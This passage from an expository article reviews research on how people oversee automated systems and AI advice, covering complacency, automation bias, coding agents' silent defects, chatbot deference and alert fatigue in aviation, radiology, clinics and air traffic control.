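At a 1% error rate, the clerk who checks nothing is following the best available policy and will let ten errors through. A manager who finds one of those errors, and knows only that the clerk did not check, could easily call it complacency. The same behaviour would be complacency if the error rate were 2%.

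The p in the rule is the chance of error in the case at hand, so a confidence signal with good resolution lets the clerk check the doubtful outputs and skip the rest, even when the average chance of error is below 1.3%. The rule also leaves out the value of checks in detecting changes in the error rate. A clerk who stops checking altogether can't notice that an update has raised the rate from 1% to 2%, so there is good reason to keep checking a random sample even when no single check is worthwhile on its own.

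The firm bears most of the loss from a missed error (L), but the clerk bears much of the burden of checking (c), particularly if the firm counts invoices per hour. The clerk may therefore reasonably skip a check that the firm would want made. Making people answerable for errors is one way to close this gap, and the section on remedies reports how well it has worked.

### Whether complacency explains anything

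Sidney Dekker, a researcher on accidents and human error, goes further and argues that complacency is a folk notion, an everyday word that only renames what it is supposed to explain. A crew is said to have missed a failure because they were complacent, but the evidence that they were complacent is that they missed the failure. Substituting "self-satisfaction" or "overconfidence" does not help, because these are also labels and do not describe a mechanism that someone could look for. If every missed failure counts as evidence of complacency, no evidence could count against that explanation.

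Accident reports contain many examples of the problem Dekker describes. Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of incidents in which trains hit or nearly hit people working on the track. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, appearing in 75% of the cases going back to 2005. In one near miss, close to Doncaster in May 2015, a team walked back along a line still open to trains. They had done so earlier without incident and assumed it would be safe again. The whole team agreed that complacency had played a part, but the word seems to add little to that description of what happened.

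Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work the same article describes, proposed a more useful question about such cases: did the workers fail to recognize the risk, or did they recognize it and accept it? Workers who didn't recognize the risk need information, but if they accepted it, the solution may be to change whatever made it worth taking, such as the time it takes to have a line closed.

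I think the charge is fair against much of the everyday use of the word, but it has less force against the experiments.

Parasuraman and his co-workers predicted that steady automation would lower detection when people had other tasks, and experiments could have disproved this. Thackray and Touchstone found no loss of detection in the setting they chose, a null result that would not be possible if the idea of complacency were impossible to refute. The idea also includes a mechanism, competition between tasks for attention, which experimenters can switch on and off by adding or removing the other tasks. This defence of the idea is weaker where nobody has stated the standard of checking in advance. A manager who says that staff have become complacent about the AI, but cannot say how often it is wrong or how much time and effort a check takes, is using the word in the way that Dekker objects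 to.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If people check less as a machine improves, a better machine could in principle lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, set out a model of how this could happen and tested it on professional recruiters. (Dell'Acqua later led the experiment with the Boston consultants.)

In the model, a person sees a machine's signal about a job candidate and can either act on it or make an effort to find out the truth. The person checks only when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds the effort of checking. This is the checking rule with d and L both set to 1. Every decision is right if the machine is useless, because the person always checks, or if the machine is perfect. Between these extremes, the person leaves some cases unchecked and some of them are wrong, so over part of the range a more accurate machine makes the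 pair less accurate. The person always chooses correctly whether to check, given the effort involved, so only an employer who wants accuracy and does not bear that effort has reason to object.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters for the experiment through an online freelancing platform, paying an average of about $40 an hour plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested people's mathematics, so each had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or practically always. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. Twelve of the applications were for practice, with feedback, and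 only the other 32 counted.

Adding the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one gives these results:

| AI | Correct interview decisions | Score from 1 to 10, weighted by confidence | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Almost perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

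The clearest difference was that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than recruiters with the stronger one, a gap far too large to put down to chance, but they did not open reliably more sections of the applications. There is only weak evidence that they also made better decisions. For the choice of whom to interview, the difference was one percentage point, and chance would produce a gap that large about half the time (p = 0.52). For the score that accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on the controls).

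Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, and notes that the two groups read different descriptions of the AI as well as different accuracy figures. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other as having performed "well" and made "some". The wording alone might have changed how closely people checked the AI's work. Collins is more optimistic that the result for time would replicate.

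A more damaging point, also from Collins, is that the 85% AI would have done much better alone. Recruiters who used it were right 74.4% of the time, so their involvement cost more than ten percentage points. The checking rule does not allow for this, because it assumes that a check never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If f is the chance that it does, the condition becomes

(p × d − (1 − p) × f) × L > c.

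For the recruiters with the 85% AI, the part in brackets is 0.744 − 0.85, or about −0.11, so reviewing its answers would have left them worse off even if it had taken no effort. For those with the 75% AI, it is almost zero. Recruiters working without AI were wrong more than a quarter of the time, which also undermines the model, because it assumes that effort always leads to the truth.

So the experiment supports the claim that people spend less time on each case when they have a better machine, but it does not show that spending less time was their main problem. If recruiters with the 85% AI had accepted every recommendation without checking, they would have scored about as well as the users of the almost perfect AI and better than everyone else.

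### Coding agents and work that looks finished

A recruiter can at least see the whole application, but someone who supervises a coding agent receives a finished program, often with a report that it passed its tests, and must decide what else to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

Each participant did six short tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, meaning it failed the supplied tests and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

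Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so a manager would have learned very little about whether a defect remained by asking them if they were sure.

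In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory tests. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish effective oversight, which means finding and correcting the defect, from how careful people feel and how much checking they visibly do. In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases the participant examined a risk arising from the task's requirements, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants misread that evidence in five cases, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and repaired it in the other 26. Two more defects were fixed in other ways.

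One task shows the difference between the two kinds of check. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In the checking rule, a generic check takes little effort but its d is close to zero, so it is hardly worth even that effort. Telling people to check more often would not have helped much if they had kept making generic checks.

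After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second. They were no more likely to check, but more of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or because participants grew suspicious of the experiment. One said that failing a task suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

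Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more alert and that a single success may undo this, though they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

That caution is justified, because the 11 cases came from only six people, and the test that allowed for this gave p = 0.046, barely below the usual threshold of 0.05. Success rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so an unlucky mix of tasks could greatly affect the result for a group of 11, although the difference remained after an adjustment for task difficulty. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper gives an overall success rate of 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14 of 35, but the successes reported for the two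 groups, 12 and 1, total 13. If the missing success belonged to the smaller group, the comparison would be 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, and a simple test that treats the cases as independent would give a probability of about one in seven that so large a gap would arise by chance.

The proposed explanation also gives no obvious reason for the success rate to fall as low as 9%. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects they met before any visible failure in that round. If a failure raised people's alertness and the effect then wore off, their success rate should have fallen back to about 39%. Chance, or something about those six people and their tasks, seems at least as likely an explanation.

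Much more data supports the finding that people miss silent defects while feeling confident, but the 39% figure is specific to these defects and short exercises. Half of the programs that initially passed the tests were wrong, a far higher error rate than most firms would tolerate in a tool they kept using. That should have made checking more worthwhile, but errors had almost no consequences for the participants. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need much effort.

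## Automation bias: following wrong advice and missing what the advice leaves out

The people who missed silent defects were checking work that an agent had already finished. AI also gives advice on decisions that people still make themselves, such as whether to pay an invoice or recall a patient for more tests. Over-reliance in such decisions is usually called automation bias, which means letting a system's advice replace finding and weighing the evidence oneself.

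Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when invoice software recommends paying a plumber's duplicate bill and the clerk pays it, although the original is in the same folder. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when the software doesn't flag the duplicate and the clerk doesn't notice it either.

Complacency is defined by how often a person checks a process they are monitoring, while automation bias is defined by how they use advice and other evidence to make a decision. A clerk who opens every invoice but reads only the recommendation still shows automation bias. The two overlap most in omission errors, because a clerk who misses a problem the system didn't report has often failed to look for one.

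### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

To measure both errors, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared students who flew a simple simulator with and without a computer aid. Skitka gives the details in a final report to NASA, *Automation*, subtitled *Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half of the students had an aid that announced the events and told them what to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students who had the aid knew that it could make both kinds of mistake and that the gauges and map were always right.

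The table below shows the average number of correct responses. The figure for students without the aid on the six wrong instructions is the total minus the other rows.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

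Students with the aid therefore missed about 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, and they followed about 65% of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Students with the aid did better over the whole session, but those without it did better on the 12 events where the aid failed. The statement in the paper's abstract that people without the aid outperformed those with it applies to those 12 events.

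The participants relied too much on the aid and made these errors even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they thought it announced about 81% of events and gave the right instruction about 82% of the time, when both figures were 94%. Those who felt that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

In another experiment in the NASA report, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and having a partner made no reliable difference to either kind of error. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The partner was also doing two-digit multiplication, however, so the experiment did not test a dedicated checker. Skitka adds that a companion study also found automation bias in pairs of professional pilots, though it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

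*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming on an aircraft. Pilots with an aid made more correct decisions than pilots without one when the aid was right, but did worse when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only showed where the ice was.

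### Failing to look and failing to believe

A person can follow wrong advice without looking at the other evidence, or can look at it and give it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that much of what researchers call automation bias is a failure to look, not a bias in weighing evidence. They extended their explanation of complacency to advice, which draws attention away from other sources of information, and treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same shift in attention.

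The best evidence on automation bias comes from experiments that recorded what people looked at. In work by Bahner and colleagues, reviewed by Manzey and colleagues, people supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one experiment and 75% in another. Most of those who followed it had not fully checked it against the available readings. Few of the people who had looked at all the readings followed it.

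Skitka tested whether people prefer a computer's advice to gauge readings when they are shown both. Seventy students imagined being a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The computer indicates a fire in engine 1, but the gauges show engine 2 failing. In each of 18 versions of the case, the students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. This suggests that the students in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and discounted them. However, a written scenario that gives exact reliabilities removes most of the difficulty of the real decision.

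In their experiments, Manzey and colleagues found signs of three reasons people make commission errors, not all of them lapses of attention. Some people checked too little, some saw the contradictory readings but discounted them, and some looked at the readings without taking them in. A record of which screens a worker opened would reveal only the first of these.

### Radiologists and doctors given wrong advice

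In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms apiece and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as an AI's. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

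| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Experience helped, but they still gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

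Every radiologist had an AI suggestion for every image, so the experiment does not show how often they would have been right alone. The drop from about 80% to 20% therefore does not measure the harm the AI did. If the least experienced group would have scored 60% on the 12 images without advice, wrong advice lowered their score by 40 points, not 60. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures to practice, because the system was simulated.

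Trials with language models also often lack a baseline without AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) compares doctors who receive erroneous recommendations with doctors who receive error-free ones, so any difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. A study of 223 health professionals, summarised in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline without AI. Correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a chance above 10% cannot grow tenfold), and incorrect support lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

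*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) used real hospital admission records. Doctors gave a diagnosis, then answered again after seeing a language model's response and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce the effect. The odds ratio was 46, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is practically unknown. The result is also weak evidence of over-reliance because it groups unchanged answers with worse ones, and a doctor who keeps the same answer after reading bad advice has not followed it. The doctors also rated the biased responses lower, so some of them probably noticed something was wrong.

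### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that automation bias is too narrow a concept for chatbots. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer as one's own judgement, with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person still reasons about the problem but uses a tool for part of it, such as a calculator for one step.

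Three experiments with 1,372 people used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, five machines make five widgets in five minutes, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many say 100 minutes, but the correct answer is five minutes.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers overall, at 77% compared with 65%, although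 about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the right answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The second figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have made the same mistake unaided. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points across all the puzzles with wrong answers, and people opened the chat on 52.8% of those. If the chatbot had no influence when they left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they opened it. So for every 100 wrong answers people saw, they followed about 80, but would have got more than 50 of those puzzles wrong anyway.

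Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of who followed wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were more likely to resist them in the first experiment, but in the second, scores did not predict whether people who opened the chat followed its answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking opened the chat less often and did better when it was wrong, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its answers. Their advantage seems to have come mostly from solving the puzzle themselves.

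These results show that people adopted many wrong answers, but "surrender" also implies that they did not think the answers through, which the experiments did not measure. Someone who thought about the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing would give the same answer as someone who copied it without thinking.

### When following wrong advice is the best policy

A high rate of commission errors is not in itself evidence of bias, because a clerk can follow the best available policy and still accept some wrong advice. Suppose the software picks the right budget code for 900 of 1,000 invoices, a clerk working alone would get 800 right, and the clerk cannot tell which of the software's codes are wrong. Accepting every code gives 100 errors, all of them commission errors, while ignoring the software gives 200 errors, none of them commission errors.

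Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not inherently irrational, and their results illustrate why. They set the chatbot to be wrong about half the time, yet people who had it still got about 51% of the puzzles right overall, compared with 46% for people working alone. Participants also had no reason to expect deliberate errors, and those who thought chatbots were usually better than them at such puzzles had good reason to follow this one.

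An older trial shows how following AI advice too little can lower accuracy. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors a language model in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors who accepted all its answers would probably have scored much better, although they would have made more commission errors.

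To demonstrate bias, an experimenter has to show that people could have done better with the information and time they had. The experiment by Skitka and colleagues comes close to showing this. The gauges were always right, and the students knew it. Students without the aid caught almost all the events that students with the aid missed, and their joystick tracking was not significantly worse. A student with the aid who also kept watching the gauges could therefore have benefited from the prompts and avoided most of the errors.

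The mammography experiment is harder to interpret. If the percentages refer to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the images right overall. They rejected more right suggestions than wrong ones, so they would have done better by accepting every suggestion, which would have given them 70%. They may have been unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and if so, deferring to the AI was sensible even on the images where it misled them. The very experienced radiologists got about 71% right and overruled nearly half of the wrong suggestions, so the images must have contained evidence that an experienced reader could use. Following a wrong suggestion could therefore be good judgement in a novice, even if it was a bias in an expert who had the skill to see the error.

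In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each right answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw from the chatbot, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed more of its right answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%), which suggests that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier of the chatbot. At least some of the earlier deference was therefore avoidable, although even with pay and feedback people still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

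A stricter test would give people identical advice from a computer and from another source they know to be equally accurate. Automation bias, in the literal sense, would mean following the computer more often. Skitka's engine scenario was a test of this kind, and on average participants did not favour the computer.

### The Swedish mammography trial

All these experiments measure what happens when advice is wrong. An employer or a hospital also needs to know how often the advice is wrong, and whether the gains from good advice outweigh the losses from bad advice. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) answered this for one use of AI in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which reports a trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden. They randomly assigned half the women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination,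 and half to screening with AI support.

Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

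In these results, specificity should have fallen if radiologists had often accepted the AI's false alarms, and interval cancers should have become more common if they had often missed cancers because the AI did not point them out. Neither happened, although individual radiologists may still have made both kinds of error, with the AI's help being enough to make up for them.

The workflow was very different from that in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, where the AI suggested the category that the radiologist had to choose, so agreeing with it completed the task. In Sweden, the AI sorted examinations for reading by one or two radiologists, which directed human attention to the cases that most needed it. It also helped detect cancers, so what it marked or left unmarked could still mislead radiologists. But its advice came from a working system, whereas the researchers in the experiment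 had made 30% of the suggestions wrong.

If only 2% of the AI's suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced radiologists remained as accurate with right and wrong suggestions as Dratsch and colleagues measured, they would get about 78% of images right instead of 62%. But they might check less carefully if errors were that rare, as people did in the complacency experiments with steady automation.

The Swedish trial provides stronger evidence that AI support increases cancer detection than that it improves health. The published rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI support, most of the additional cancers would therefore have gone undetected until at least the next screening. Some were probably dangerous cancers that doctors caught early, and others might never have caused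 harm. The trial compared AI support with two human readers, so it doesn't show how well a clinic would do if it kept one radiologist for every examination and added an AI that suggested the answer.

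## False alarms and alert fatigue

Workers can also ignore a system that is right often enough to be worth hearing, particularly when it raises many false alarms.

### Why accurate detectors raise mostly false alarms

Suppose the clerk's invoice software improves slightly while the firm's suppliers become more honest. The software still catches 90% of frauds, but it now flags 9% of honest invoices instead of 10%, and the share of invoices that are fraudulent falls from 2% to 1%. Out of 1,000 invoices, the software flags 9 of the 10 frauds and about 89 of the 990 honest invoices. So only about 9% of its alarms are true, down from 16%.

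The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the base rate b, the hit rate h (also called sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate f:

PPV = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

With these figures it is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 0.092.

The same result is easier to see in odds. Before the software runs, the odds that an invoice is fraudulent are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by h / f, which is 10, making them 10 to 99. The alarm is strong evidence of fraud, but fraud is so rare that most alarms are still false. Even if the software caught every fraud, the PPV would rise only to 10%. For half the alarms to be true, the software would have to flag fewer than 1% of honest invoices. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observed that detectors of dangerous conditions often have a low PPV even when they are very sensitive and have very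 strict thresholds.

Silence from the same software is highly trustworthy, since only one of the 902 invoices without an alarm is a fraud.

Air traffic controllers receive similar proportions of nuisance alerts. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in American en route centres were nuisances. The estimate is based partly on whether and when controllers responded, so it assumes that they were usually right when they did not respond to an alert.

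### Who chooses the threshold

Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. If the costs are known, the checking rule also gives the best threshold. An alarm is worth raising when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the cost of investigating. A ten-minute investigation costs the firm about $6.70 of the clerk's time. If a typical fraud costs the firm $500, the software should flag every invoice with more than a 1.3% chance of being fraudulent. Alarms just above that threshold will be false almost 99 times in 100 and still be worth raising, so a high share of false alarms does not prove the design is bad.

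However, the person who sets the threshold rarely bears the consequences of both missed frauds and false alarms. After a missed fraud, somebody can point to the invoice and ask why the software passed it. Each false alarm takes ten minutes of the clerk's day, but no incident report records that time. A vendor that expects to lose a $50,000 contract over one embarrassing miss would want a threshold about a hundred times lower than the firm should want, even if the vendor counts the clerk's time. If it ignores that time, its safest choice is to flag everything.

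The calculation also assumes that the clerk investigates every alarm. Suppose a loose threshold flags 90% of frauds but produces so many alarms that the clerk opens only half of them. The firm then finds 45% of its frauds. If a strict threshold flags 70% and the clerk opens nine alarms in ten, the firm finds 63%. These response rates are invented, but they show why a designer needs to know how people react to false alarms.

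### Compliance and reliance on silence

*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, separates two responses to an alarm system. Compliance is the tendency to do what an alert prompts. Reliance, in the paper's narrow sense, is the tendency to take no action when there is no alert, so "reliance on silence" is a clearer name. In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance on silence. For example, if a clerk's software flags many honest invoices but never misses a fraudulent one, the clerk has reason to doubt the flags but no reason to check unflagged invoices.

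Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), a technical report they published as a journal article the next year. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that announced every gauge failure correctly. The other two groups had aids that were right on 60% of the 80 trials. One aid's 32 errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

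When an alarm was true, students with the false-alarm aid took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect aid. Students whose aid missed failures took 0.37 seconds, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance on the aid's silence, as students with the false-alarm aid were apparently watching a gauge they could safely have ignored. Before any alarm had sounded, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students whose aid missed failures and 98 and 131 in the other two groups. The report's wording implies that the last two figures were swapped, but the false-alarm group did worse than both.

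Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage people's trust in the whole aid because they are immediately obvious, while misses may go unnoticed. This would be similar to the way people often reject an aid after seeing it make an error. They also point out that the false-alarm group heard more alarms, 72 compared with 40 or 8 in the other groups, and that the interruptions themselves might have been distracting.

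The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms affect how people respond when an alarm is silent. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants and found no obvious sign of this effect, although they had not designed the experiments to detect it. Both groups of researchers found that false alarms reduce compliance.

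### The 70% estimate

An aid can be so unreliable that people would do better without it. In a 2007 review, *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies and put the break-even point at a reliability of about 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

Reliability here means overall accuracy, so the invoice software is 91% reliable, far above the break-even point, even though 91% of its alarms are false. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, both faulty aids were 60% reliable. Students whose aid missed failures detected them about as well and as fast as students without an aid, but those whose aid gave false alarms did clearly worse on both measures.

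An aid's usefulness also depends heavily on whether the user can check the underlying evidence. Someone who can check an alarm in two seconds may benefit from an aid that is usually wrong, because the false alarms waste almost no time. The 70% figure is a reasonable warning sign for laboratory-like tasks in which problems are common, but a poor standard for choosing software that looks for rare problems.

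### Three explanations of alert fatigue

Alert fatigue occurs when people who receive many alerts, most of little use, respond to them less over time. At least three things could cause it, and each would produce different results.

In 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described the cry-wolf effect, in which false alarms lead people to disbelieve the system. If he is right, people should respond less as they experience more false alarms, and explaining what went wrong should help. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing note on public warnings, reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond as readily to the next warning.

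People may instead match their responses to the share of alarms that are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they did a demanding task. About 90% roughly matched their response rate to those proportions, and the rest answered all the alarms or none. If this is the explanation, the number of alarms should not matter, and a clerk who gets ten a day should answer the same share as one who gets a hundred, as long as the alarms are equally reliable. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind this research, Bliss (1993) found that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task also had modest effects on responses.

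The simplest explanation is overload. People have too many alerts, or too much other work, to deal with each one properly. If this is right, the response rate should fall as the load rises, even if every alert is true, and recover when the load drops.

Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are true is understandable but rarely sensible. If 30% of alarms are true, workers can't tell which, and missing a real problem is as bad as responding to a false alarm, then ignoring every alarm is the right decision 70% of the time. Answering 30% of them at random is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If missing a real problem is far worse than a wasted response, answering every alarm is best. Depending on how bad each mistake is, either answering every alarm or ignoring them all does at least as well as answering some at random.

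Manzey and colleagues found in their first experiment that a group's average response rate can seem to match the share of true alarms even when few people respond that way. They had 56 students check the output of a simulated chemical plant, with no way to verify an alarm. The average response rate was about 16% when a tenth of the alarms were true, and it rose as that share increased. But 35 of the 56 students answered nearly all the alarms or nearly none. Among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some, and three answered practically all. A manager who knew only that a team opened half its alerts could not tell whether each person opened about half or some opened nearly all and others almost none.

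Further experiments let students check an alarm against the raw data. Most then checked alarms rather than ignoring them, even when 90% were false, and doubling the effort of a check made little difference. When students also had a third task, the group whose alarms were 90% false ignored most of them, and 3 of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. Disbelief and overload therefore seem to combine, so that people ignore unreliable alarms mainly when they have no means or no time to check them.

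Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. They had often acted before the alert sounded. Controllers may tolerate so many false alerts because they are already watching the aircraft on radar, and can judge an alert in a way that the students in the first plant experiment could not.

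### Reminders to family doctors

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested explanations of alert fatigue on records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. Between 2010 and mid-2013 these clinicians received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings.

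Clinicians' acceptance of reminders did not depend on how many patients they saw or how many visits they handled, which is evidence against a general effect of being busy. Acceptance did fall by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. Ancker and colleagues interpret this as a sign of cognitive overload, but doctors may simply have had time to act on a fixed number of reminders. In that case, adding one reminder to the median of 3.2 per visit would lower the acceptance rate by 24% with no loss of attention, which is well within the margin of error of 18% to 40%. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit also accepted more reminders, whereas simple overload would lead them to accept fewer.

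About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. For every five-point increase in the share of repeats, acceptance fell by 10%. The researchers could not inspect a million alerts, so they used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative ones. On that assumption, the result fits both matching and the cry-wolf effect. Clinicians may also have been making consistent decisions, since a doctor who had a good reason to decline a test in March may have the same reason in May. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 52% when they had accepted it.

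If people learn to ignore an alert through exposure, their response rate to a new one should start high and then decline. Only one of six new reminders followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination in older people, many of whom would have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is weak evidence against the cry-wolf effect, because clinicians who already received thousands of alerts a year might have distrusted a new one from the start. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

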